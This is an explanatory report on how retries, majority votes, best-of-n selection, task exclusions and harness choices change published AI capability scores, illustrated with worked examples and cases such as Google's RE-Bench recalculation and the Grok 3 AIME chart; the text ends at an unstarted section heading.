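# Disclosing Post-Processing, Filtering and Human Editing in AI Capability Evaluations

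## From a model's output to a reported score

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator, who may be the developer, a government institute or an outside company, gives the system a set of tasks, grades its answers and publishes the result, usually as a single percentage. That percentage often reflects more than the model, meaning the trained network that produces the text, though readers tend to take it as a property of the model alone. Before publication, someone may have run each task several times and kept one answer, removed tasks from the count, or corrected an answer by hand. The software around the model can also affect the score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on the same set of puzzle games, 62.7% and 98.6%, both at the model's highest reasoning setting.

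### One question, from prompt to percentage

A hypothetical test has 100 questions about dates. One is "How many days is it from 3 March to 19 November?", and the answer key lists 261.

The evaluator puts the question inside a prompt, which might also tell the model to reason step by step and to finish with a line that begins "Answer:". The prompt is sent through a harness, the code around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and loops and collects its answers. In the date test, the harness might let the model run short programs. Names for this code vary. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, uses "scaffold", while Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the larger system that runs a whole evaluation.

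The model generates some reasoning and ends with "8 months and 16 days". That is correct, but the answer key gives a number of days. This was one attempt, meaning one complete try at one task, from prompt to final answer. The harness requires whole-number answers, so it sends the text back with a request for days. The model then makes a retry, which is a further attempt made because of what happened in an earlier one. The retry gives 262 because the model counted both end dates.

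The evaluator has also set the harness to collect four more attempts. Before comparing the five attempts, the code has to find the answer in each one, a step called answer extraction. A strict program that looks only for the "Answer:" line finds nothing in an output that ends with "so it is 261 days in all". A looser program takes the last number in each text, which gives 262, 261, 260, 261 and 261. A selector then picks one of these answers. Here the selector is a simple vote, which picks 261, but it could also be a test, another model or a person.

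Then the grader decides whether the answer is correct. For dates, a program that checks for equality with the key is enough. For software, the grader is usually a suite of tests, and for essays or proofs it may be a second model or a person. Systems that act in the world need more care, and Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end a run by reporting that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation is in the database.

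The task list can change even after grading. A reviewer might notice that "from 3 March to 19 November" may or may not include both days, and strike the question from the test. The evaluator's removal of a task or run from the count is called an exclusion. The evaluator then averages the results over the remaining tasks, and perhaps over several runs of the whole test, to get the headline number.

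If the question stays in, it counts as a success, although the model's first complete answer failed. Across all 100 questions the effect might look like this (the numbers are as invented as the test):

| Steps applied, each row adding to the one above | Solved | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete output only | 62 | 100 | 62% |
| Retries after badly formed answers | 66 | 100 | 66% |
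| Vote over five attempts | 73 | 100 | 73% |
| Four ambiguous questions removed | 73 | 96 | 76% |

The 62% is the raw score, which is the share of all tasks that a model's first complete output solves, with no selection, outcome-based retry, repair or human help. Every other row is a processed score, which an evaluator computes after applying one or more further steps to the outputs, the runs or the task list. The last three points come from removing four questions from the denominator. In this example the model had failed all four, so its score rose without it solving any more tasks.

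### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A vote over five attempts can be useful only because a model usually gives varying outputs to the same prompt, mainly by design.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula with an adjustable setting T, the temperature, turns the scores into probabilities:

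p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the software picks a token other than the most likely one more than a third of the time. The top token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 45% at T = 2. In the date question, one draw may determine whether the model starts counting on 3 March or 4 March, and the rest of the answer follows from that.

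Some variation remains even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top token. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can change which ranks first. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can therefore yield different tokens alone and in a batch. Customers of a commercial service have little control over this variation. A Thinking Machines paper that Willison (2025) quotes attributes most of it to server load, which keeps changing the batch size. Engineers can fix the order of addition, but this slows the computation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about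 20% in matrix multiplication for one such method, which still does not give identical results on different types of chip.

How much rounding changes a score depends heavily on the model and the test. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, so the highest and lowest scores differed by more than that. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed this variation. On another mathematics test, MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The 9-point figure therefore indicates how much scores can vary for small models on tests like AIME, but it is a poor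 estimate of the noise in benchmarks generally.

The output of a system that uses tools can also vary because a web page changes between runs, a database gets a new row, or a connection times out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed (the number that makes the random draws repeatable) doesn't prevent any of these changes.

So a single attempt is a sample. The mean over many independent runs estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can be far larger. If the model solves the date question in 60% of attempts, its first output still enters the raw score as either a success or a failure. The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that measure AI, gives the example of a model that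 solves 83 out of 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

### "Raw" is a convention

Every score, even a raw one, depends on the prompt, harness and grader that someone chose before there was anything to count.

GPQA-Diamond is a very simple benchmark, with 198 multiple-choice science questions, yet Epoch AI found that four widely used code libraries run it with different prompts and with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tested one open model with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between repeated runs of the same setup. Epoch AI's own rule for a plain run is to use each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question). Another evaluator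 could adopt a different but equally sensible rule.

These choices matter more when the model works through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which the model, harness and tasks stayed the same and only the memory and processing power changed. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra room made the test more reliable, mostly by preventing crashes, and the change in score stayed within noise. Beyond that, the test became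 easier because the model could succeed with approaches that had not fitted before, such as installing large packages.

It can also be unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins. Under the definition used here, a model that runs its own program, gets an error and fixes it before giving a final answer is still on its first attempt, while a new attempt begins when the harness rejects a finished answer and asks again. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists retries and validators in its glossary as parts of a harness, so an evaluator who follows it could in good faith describe the 66% in the table as what the model scores "with our harness".

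The raw score is still useful as a fixed point for measuring the effect of later steps, provided that the prompt, harness, grader and machine are reported with it. These concerns also should not extend to every published score. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs and found that most agreed closely.

### What a score is evidence of

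In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) use the term "evaluated subject" for what a capability claim is about. They ask evaluators to state its identity (name, version and any further training) and its operational context (settings, tools and budget). In practice, a score may describe any of three subjects, and headlines rarely make clear which.

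It may describe the model alone. Strictly, nobody can observe that, but a plain question with a plain prompt and one answer comes close.

More often the score describes a model with its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states, "Benchmarks rarely measure AI models in isolation." OpenAI had an interest in making the point, since one of its models had just scored badly with someone else's harness. But ARC Prize, the evaluator on the other side of that dispute, used similar language when it ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where the model could write and execute its own code, describing the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The 73% in the date test also describes a model with its harness, so it is good evidence about a product that asks the model five times and takes a vote, but weak evidence about one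 that asks once.

A score may also describe people working with a model. Human uplift studies are designed to measure this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the same international network, treats such studies as a separate kind of evaluation, and Carro and colleagues leave them out of capability evaluation altogether. But people sometimes intervene in ordinary tests too. If somebody sees the 262 and types "are you sure you should count both days?", and the model corrects itself, the person and the model have succeeded together. Without a comparison group of people working without the model, nobody can tell how much the model contributed. The help that people gave in the first round of First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems,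 raises the same difficulty.

### Change, silence and mismatch

Complaints about processed scores run together three things that call for different responses.

Changing the score is objectionable only if the step that does so doesn't suit the claim, for instance because it relied on an answer key or a patient expert that nobody would have outside the test. Retries and votes raised the date test score from 62% to 73%, and a company that plans to use the model with retries and votes would want to know the 73%.

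A report can also omit a step that the evaluator applied. This does harm even if the step did not change the score. If the model had solved three of the four ambiguous questions, removing them would have left the score at 73%, but a reader who knew only that some questions had been removed could not have worked that out.

The last is mismatch, a comparison of two scores made with different steps. If the processed 76% is compared with a rival model's raw 70%, the weaker model may well appear to lead. The comparison is worthless even if both reports are complete and honest. Something close to this happened with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize clearly labelled the two harnesses it used, but the comparison that spread ignored the difference. It set Astra's best score of 99.9%, achieved with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context-management features, against the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol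 scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had done the same. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain on 7.8% but smaller than the one reported to readers.

Under a useful rule from NAAIMES, evaluators should always grade all the models in a comparison with the same criteria and the same graders. They may generate the outputs differently if they want to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. Disclosure alone cannot make mismatched scores comparable. A reader who learns that the 76% came from retries, a vote and four deleted questions knows not to compare it with the rival's 70%, but still has no score to use instead. Getting one would require the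 first outputs or a new run.

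## Choosing among several attempts

Evaluators often run each task more than once, and the meaning of the score depends on how they use the extra attempts. Averaging the results of all attempts makes the score more precise without raising its expected value. But the score can rise a great deal if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, or uses a selector to choose which attempt to grade.

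### Averages over trials

A single run of a test and the mean of m runs both estimate pass@1, but the mean is less noisy. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of m independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√m.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) shows roughly how large this noise is on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Over repeated runs of the full set, a Gemini model averaged 93.4% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and Qwen-Coder averaged 82.4% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. By the formula, the mean of five Qwen-Coder runs would have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the mean of 25 runs would have one of 0.4. Further runs do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems.

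The labels "pass@1, averaged over five trials" and "pass@5" are easy to confuse because both involve five attempts per task. For a model that solves every task 60% of the time, the first score is 60% and the second is 99%.

### At least one success in k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to score Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They wrote HumanEval for the purpose, and an attempt succeeded if the program passed the problem's unit tests, which are short checks that code gives the right results. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy score, so they drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated for each problem

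pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

They then averaged the results over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. In the date question from the previous section, three of the five collected answers were right. One of them was a retry, but if we count it as an ordinary attempt, the five answers form ten pairs. Only one pair, 262 and 260, has no right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%.

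Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes two attempts. The chances of zero, one and two successes are 25%, 50% and 25%. For these outcomes, the biased formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5% when weighted by their chances. The unbiased formula given earlier gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

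Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@k, which also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. If p_i is the chance of success on task i, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. If every task has a success chance of 0.2, pass@8 is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. If half the tasks have a chance of 0.4 and the other half have none, pass@1 is still 20%, but eight attempts will solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, so pass@8 is only 49%. If the model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and always fails the rest, pass@8 is also 20%. A pass@1 of 20% is therefore compatible with any pass@8 between 20% and 83%.

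Pass@k measures how many tasks a model can solve at least occasionally, which pass@1 does not show. It becomes less useful as k grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve everything. In their tests, a small Google model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pass@k loses its usefulness much sooner on multiple-choice tests, since blind guessing among four options has a pass@8 of 90%.

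The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. For one of the Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a success. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each measure, the scores come from different configurations of the model, and readers need to know both temperatures.

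### What the selector contributes

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues compare it to the choice of an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A working system has to choose without one, and "best-of-n" is the usual name for generating n attempts and having a selector return one of them. Let s be the chance that the selector returns a correct attempt when at least one exists. Then, with k attempts,

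score = s × pass@k

because no selector can succeed when every attempt has failed. Picking at random gives an expected score equal to pass@1, which makes its s equal to pass@1 / pass@k. In the example where every task has a 0.2 chance, that is 0.2 / 0.83, or 0.24. A selector with a lower s than this would do worse than simply taking the first attempt.

Readers can calculate s for several real selectors from published results. Besides the two papers above, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives both numbers for three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions.

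| Study and test | Attempts | Selector | Pass@k | Score after selection | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval | 100 | Model's own average log-probability | 77.5% | 44.5% | 0.57 |
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 100 | Vote or reward model | 82.9% | 40.5% | 0.49 |
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 10,000 | Vote or reward model | 98.4% | 41.4% | 0.42 |
| Ma and Zhang, competition mathematics | 16 | Majority vote | 87.7% | 78.4% | 0.89 |

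(A reward model is a second model that has learned to score answers. For the MATH benchmark, the table shows whichever selection method gained most from the extra attempts.)

The HumanEval row comes from a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems when it generated one program for each. Compared with that score, choosing the program whose tokens the model gave the highest average probability added 7 points, and choosing with the unit tests, as pass@100 effectively does, added 40. The same model wrote all the programs, so the 33-point difference between the two methods came from access to the tests used for grading.

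On MATH, making a hundred times more attempts produced correct answers to nearly all the problems, but the score for the selected answers changed by less than one point. Neither voting nor reward models could pick out the correct answers from the thousands of wrong ones.

Brown and colleagues got their best-known result on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, which they compare with a record of 43% for a single attempt by a stronger system. The 56% is a pass@250, meaning that a bug counted as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. It's a fair estimate for a programmer who already has a complete set of tests for the bug, but the comparison with 43% sets 250 graded attempts against one. Their cost comparison is more convincing, and it suggests that many cheap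 attempts can be better value when good tests are available. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

A selector can also bring in ability that the model lacks. Ma and Zhang tried several ways of overturning a vote among 16 responses. In one, the same model wrote eight programs to solve the question, and the harness replaced the voted answer if at least six of them agreed on another. This corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. In another, a second model, the helper, answered the question eight times. Stronger helpers improved the weakest model's score at some agreement thresholds, but the pair never did as well as the helper alone. A report that attributed such a score to the weaker model would be crediting it with work done mostly by the helper. The same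 concern applies when the selector is a human expert, as it was for some answers in First Proof.

### When a vote goes wrong

A majority vote needs no answer key, tests or second model, so anyone who can generate several attempts can use it. The argument for it comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies to language models. If there are two options and each independent voter is right with a probability above one half, adding enough voters makes the majority almost certain to be right. With a probability of 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and at 0.4 a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

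When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even if that is less than half. A right answer that appears in 30% of attempts will win if the other 70% are scattered over many different mistakes, but lose if 40% of the attempts make the same mistake. In the second case, more attempts make the loss more certain. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this from the law of large numbers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of a vote approaches a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. A reward model that weights the votes can raise this limit if it scores correct solutions higher on average.

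The two earlier example tests show how much depends on the mistakes. The table assumes eight attempts per task, with ties broken at random.

| Measure | Every task 0.2 | Half 0.4, half 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, or the mean of eight trials | 20% | 20% |
| Vote, all wrong answers identical | 3% | 14% |
| Vote, all wrong answers different | 54% | 45% |
| Selector with s = 0.5 | 42% | 25% |
| Pass@8 | 83% | 49% |

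In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on individual questions. Two small models answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, a 64-sample vote lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet overall scores rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

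Both findings can be true because the losses were common and the gains, though rare, were sometimes as large as 70 points. The share of questions harmed overstates the damage, since it includes questions that a model gets right in only 10% of attempts and almost never after a vote. The models were also weak, with Llama scoring barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Ma and Zhang's 78.4% better indicates what a vote does for models that usually answer correctly. But on the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, Bahuguna found that the vote was right only 28.6% of the time, which is a reason for caution about treating agreement as a sign of confidence.

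Voting also works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer. Two attempts at a math problem may both end in 261, but two essays or two programs are almost never identical, so nearly every answer gets a single vote. For such tasks a developer needs another way to select an answer, and the result depends partly on how good that method is.

### Google's AI research score

Google DeepMind raised one of its published scores almost fivefold in 2025 by changing how it combined attempts. The score was on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. One task asks an AI agent to make a training script run faster without changing the model it produces. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the poor starting solution provided, and 1 means it matched a reference solution by the task's author.

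Gemini 2.5 Pro's average had been about 0.15. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives 0.73 for the same version of the model and says that Google recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". Other accounts give the new figure as 0.72.

That methodology gives the agent a total of 32 hours per task, which can be divided among runs in any way. Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes dividing this time into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google made 64 of the 45-minute runs, repeatedly drew 43 of them at random, and took the highest score from each draw. This is best-of-43, with the task's own score used to select the best run.

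Using the score to choose a run is reasonable on most of these tasks because the agent can see its score while it works, so it could keep its best run without outside help. Google used the mean on the one task that hides the score. The 0.73 is therefore a fair measure of what the model achieves with 32 hours and many tries, while the 0.15 was closer to the result of a typical run.

The two numbers support different arguments about risk, and the May card mixed them. Next to the new 0.73, it kept a sentence putting the model's average at roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and it still cited "poor median performance" as a reason to think the model could not speed up AI research much. The technical report no longer relies on the median. It puts the model's best runs at 50% to 125% of the best human-written solutions and explains that Google had set its alert threshold above human performance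 because the tasks are short and need little context. In both documents Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but a reader with only the old score would have accepted that conclusion for a reason that the new score undermines.

### Votes and trials in model reports

xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025 with a chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The chart credited Grok 3 with a vote over 64 attempts but showed only single attempts for OpenAI's o3-mini. OpenAI employees objected, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts in the past.

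Whether Grok 3 was scored on one attempt or on a vote among several decided whether it or o3-mini came first. The April version of Google's card lists single and multiple attempts in separate rows. On AIME 2025, Grok 3 scored 77.3% with one attempt and 93.3% with the vote, while o3-mini scored 86.5% with one attempt. Grok 3 was therefore about 9 points behind when both models had one attempt, and about 7 points ahead when only Grok 3 had the vote. A vote might have raised o3-mini's score too, but the table doesn't include that figure.

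A reader also could not correct for the vote by subtracting a standard amount. In the same table, using multiple attempts raised Grok 3's score by 16 points on AIME 2025, 9 on a programming test, 4 on GPQA-Diamond and 2 on a test with images.

Anthropic published two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same month, 62.3% and a "high compute" score of 70.3%. It produced the second by generating several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke existing tests, and having a scoring model choose from the rest. Labelling the scores separately let readers choose the one they needed, but the label is missing from Google's table, which has no separate row for multiple attempts on this benchmark and lists Claude at 70.3% beside Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.8%.

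Gemini's 63.8% does not establish a lead over Anthropic's 62.3%, because only Gemini's figure was selected from several attempts. Google's card describes its scores as pass@1 unless it indicates otherwise, and it lists SWE-bench as an exception. Google's harness sampled several trajectories for that benchmark and re-scored them using the model's own judgement. Anthropic also published a selected score, but the two companies used different selectors and an unknown number of attempts. Only Anthropic published a score without selection as well.

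Sometimes a developer's comparison favours its competitors by giving them more attempts. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares Deep Think's single-attempt result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with best-of-32 results for other models. However, the term "single attempt" leaves out that Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before giving its one answer.

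Developers also change their rules from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged over 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5, over 25 for Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and over 5 again for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for which it also specified default sampling settings and maximum reasoning effort. Google averaged over 10 trials for Gemini 3. These changes affect the precision of the scores and leave their expected values alone, so they are a minor obstacle to comparison. (Anthropic also turned reasoning on with Opus 4.6, which matters more.)

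Changing the number of votes from one model to the next makes their scores harder to compare. On AIME, OpenAI used a vote over 64 attempts for o1 and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped the vote, but it also let the model use tools. A trend line through those three results would reflect both progress in the models and two changes in the test. Many of OpenAI's published results also omit the number of trials, so readers can't tell whether a one-point gain is larger than the noise.

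Thresholds can lose their meaning in the same way. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* reports that Anthropic once planned to count a task in a risk evaluation as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and later used pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. A task that the model solves 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing under the first rule, but adds an average of 0.1 of a task to the score under the second. A threshold chosen for one rule is therefore far too high or too low for the other.

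### Choosing among versions of a model

Developers can also test several versions of a model, or the same version several times, and publish the best score. This inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. For example, Qwen-Coder's HumanEval score has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. If a developer tested ten equally good versions once each, and the noise followed a normal distribution, the best score would on average be about 3 points above the true level. With five versions, it would be a little over 2 points above.

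A fresh run of the winning version removes this excess, because the luck in its first score doesn't carry over. If the versions really differ, the winner will keep part of its lead. Some of the remaining lead may still reflect a good fit to this particular test, and only a different test can measure how much.

The main public dispute about this concerned Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, reported that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models there and published only the results they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the study's figures and replied that developers who chose to submit fewer models were not treated unfairly, because every developer was welcome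 to submit more.

That reply addresses equal access, but the best of 27 noisy scores is too high on average even if every competitor could also submit 27 versions. It is hardest to compare with the score of a developer who submitted only one. A reader could roughly correct for this using the number of versions tested and the noise in each score, or wait for votes cast after the developer chose a version.

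## Retries and feedback during a run

A retry happens only when something triggers it, unlike planned extra attempts, which run regardless of how the first one turns out. How much a retry can inflate a score depends on the trigger and on what the model sees before it tries again.

| Trigger | What the model learns | Link to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Nothing | None, if the fault is random |
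| Timeout | Usually nothing | Often strong, since hard tasks take longer |
| Badly formatted answer | The format required | Weak to moderate |
| The model's own doubt | Nothing from outside | As strong as its ability to spot mistakes |
| Visible test | Which checks failed | Strong if the tests are good |
| Hidden grader's verdict | That the answer was wrong | Complete |

### How much a retry can add

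Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task, and its connection drops at random in a tenth of the runs. The expected score is 36% if the evaluator counts those runs as failures, but 40%, the model's pass@1, if the harness reruns them until they finish. Because a dropped connection is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right, a score with only this kind of rerun still counts as raw.

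If the harness instead reruns every failed task once, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. This is the model's pass@2, and it takes an average of 1.6 attempts per task because the harness stops after a success. With up to five attempts, the score would be 92%.

Most triggers fall between these two cases. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt is right, d the chance that a wrong answer triggers a retry, and f the chance that a right answer does. If the harness allows one retry and always keeps the second answer, then

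score = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

because a retry turns wrong into right with probability (1 − p) × d × p, and right into wrong with probability p × f × (1 − p). Random errors hit right and wrong answers equally, so d − f is zero. For the hidden grader it is 1, and with p at 0.4 the gain is the full 24 points. A format check that rejects 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would add 3.6 points. A model that doubts its right answers more often than its wrong ones would lose by retrying.

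Format checks are common. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the documentation for the code that runs its puzzle games, describes a check for moves given in a structured format. If the structure is invalid, the harness prompts the model again and does not search the text for a usable move. The retry gives the model no information about whether the move was good. In the date question, the format retry made the result worse by replacing a correct answer with 262.

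### What a verdict gives away

The model can reach 64% without learning anything from its earlier attempts. Even if the harness starts each retry with no record of them, the score rises because the evaluator uses the answer key to decide which questions the model gets to retry.

If the model does see its earlier answer and the verdict on it, it gains something more. Take a guesser on four-option questions. With three blind guesses it hits the right option at least once 58% of the time. A guesser who hears "wrong" after each miss and picks a new option does better:

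1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) + (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 75%

A fourth try would make it 100%, without any knowledge of the subject.

Most tasks have far more than four possible answers, so a bare "wrong" rules out less, but it can still be a strong hint. A model that has answered 262 may know that counting both end dates is the usual mistake and try 261 next. A test report that reads "expected 261, got 262" gives the answer away.

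The harness can also reveal whether an answer is right without stating it. If it sends "are you sure?" only after wrong answers, a model that has learned this pattern can treat the question as a sign that its answer was wrong. To avoid this, the evaluator has to ask after right answers too.

### Reruns after errors and timeouts

Evaluators routinely rerun tests after a technical fault, which is usually better than counting the fault as a model failure. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), recommends that evaluators document each fault, judge whether the affected part needs a rerun, and record what they did. It also recommends keeping full logs and tagging each run with its purpose, which lets others tell a rerun from a first try.

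The same guide recommends reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. This helps find bugs but is a risky basis for deciding what to rerun, because an evaluator who looks mainly at failures will find faults mainly in failures. Suppose a missing file affected ten runs, six of which failed. Rerunning only those six can raise the score but not lower it, and rerunning all ten avoids this bias.

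Timeouts often depend on the task, even though they look like connection errors in a log. Suppose a hypothetical test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The model always finishes the easy tasks in time and solves 70% of them. On the hard tasks, half its attempts run out of time, and it solves 20% of those it finishes. On its first attempts, it solves 35 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, for a score of 40%. If the harness reruns timeouts until every task has a finished attempt, the model solves 10 hard tasks and scores 45%. The extra 5 points come from giving the model more tries and more total time on the hard tasks than the test's rules allowed.

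Some evidence suggests that timeouts are not random. ARC Prize reports in its testing policy that timeouts, and retries that fail to resolve, occur more often at higher reasoning levels. This is a difference between settings of a model, so it doesn't establish that hard tasks time out more often within one setting, though long reasoning could plausibly cause both patterns.

ARC Prize may leave out a reasoning level that it cannot complete reliably, and commits to disclosing and explaining the omission. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that when a model did not produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. This rule cannot inflate a score, but it penalizes the model even when the provider's server was at fault. If the logs show why a task was not completed, an evaluator can do better by rerunning the task when the server never responded and counting a failure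 when the model was still working at the deadline. If the deadline was too short, the evaluator can extend it for every task and every model.

### Generate, check, revise

Many systems retry automatically. The model generates an answer, something checks it, and the model revises until the check passes or the system reaches a limit. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators notes that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness.

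Some of these loops run entirely inside the model. ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition describes TRM, a network with 7 million parameters that starts from an initial answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. The network receives no outside input between steps, so they all count as one attempt. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of static grid puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

A feedback loop can also use outside tools and still be part of the tested system. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own checking tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route planner, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a program that checked its predictions using only what any player could see on the screen.

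A feedback loop is best counted as part of the system only if the same check, with the same information, would be available in real use. That includes a programmer's existing tests and error messages from the computer, but not the benchmark's hidden tests or an evaluator who reads the output and sends back only the wrong answers. If a second model does the checking, the loop counts only if that model comes with the system, and the score then applies to both together.

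Code written by someone who has studied the benchmark is harder to classify. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 whose harness turns each screen into a list of objects and measured relations between them. It also generates a hypothesis about what each object does and a single move to test it. Separately, Banwait gave a model a briefing that explained the objects and rules of one level. The model won in 6 moves with the briefing and ran out of moves without it. The briefing was plainly outside help, and Banwait notes that no such briefing can exist for undisclosed games.

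The screen-reading code works on unseen games, so it counts as part of the agent. The agent scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of an earlier stage. But much of that gain comes from Banwait's insight into this kind of game rather than from the language model.

An early version of the same agent also shows that retries alone achieve little. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without reaching a goal. A retry helps only if the system happens to do something different or has kept something useful from an earlier attempt.

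### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

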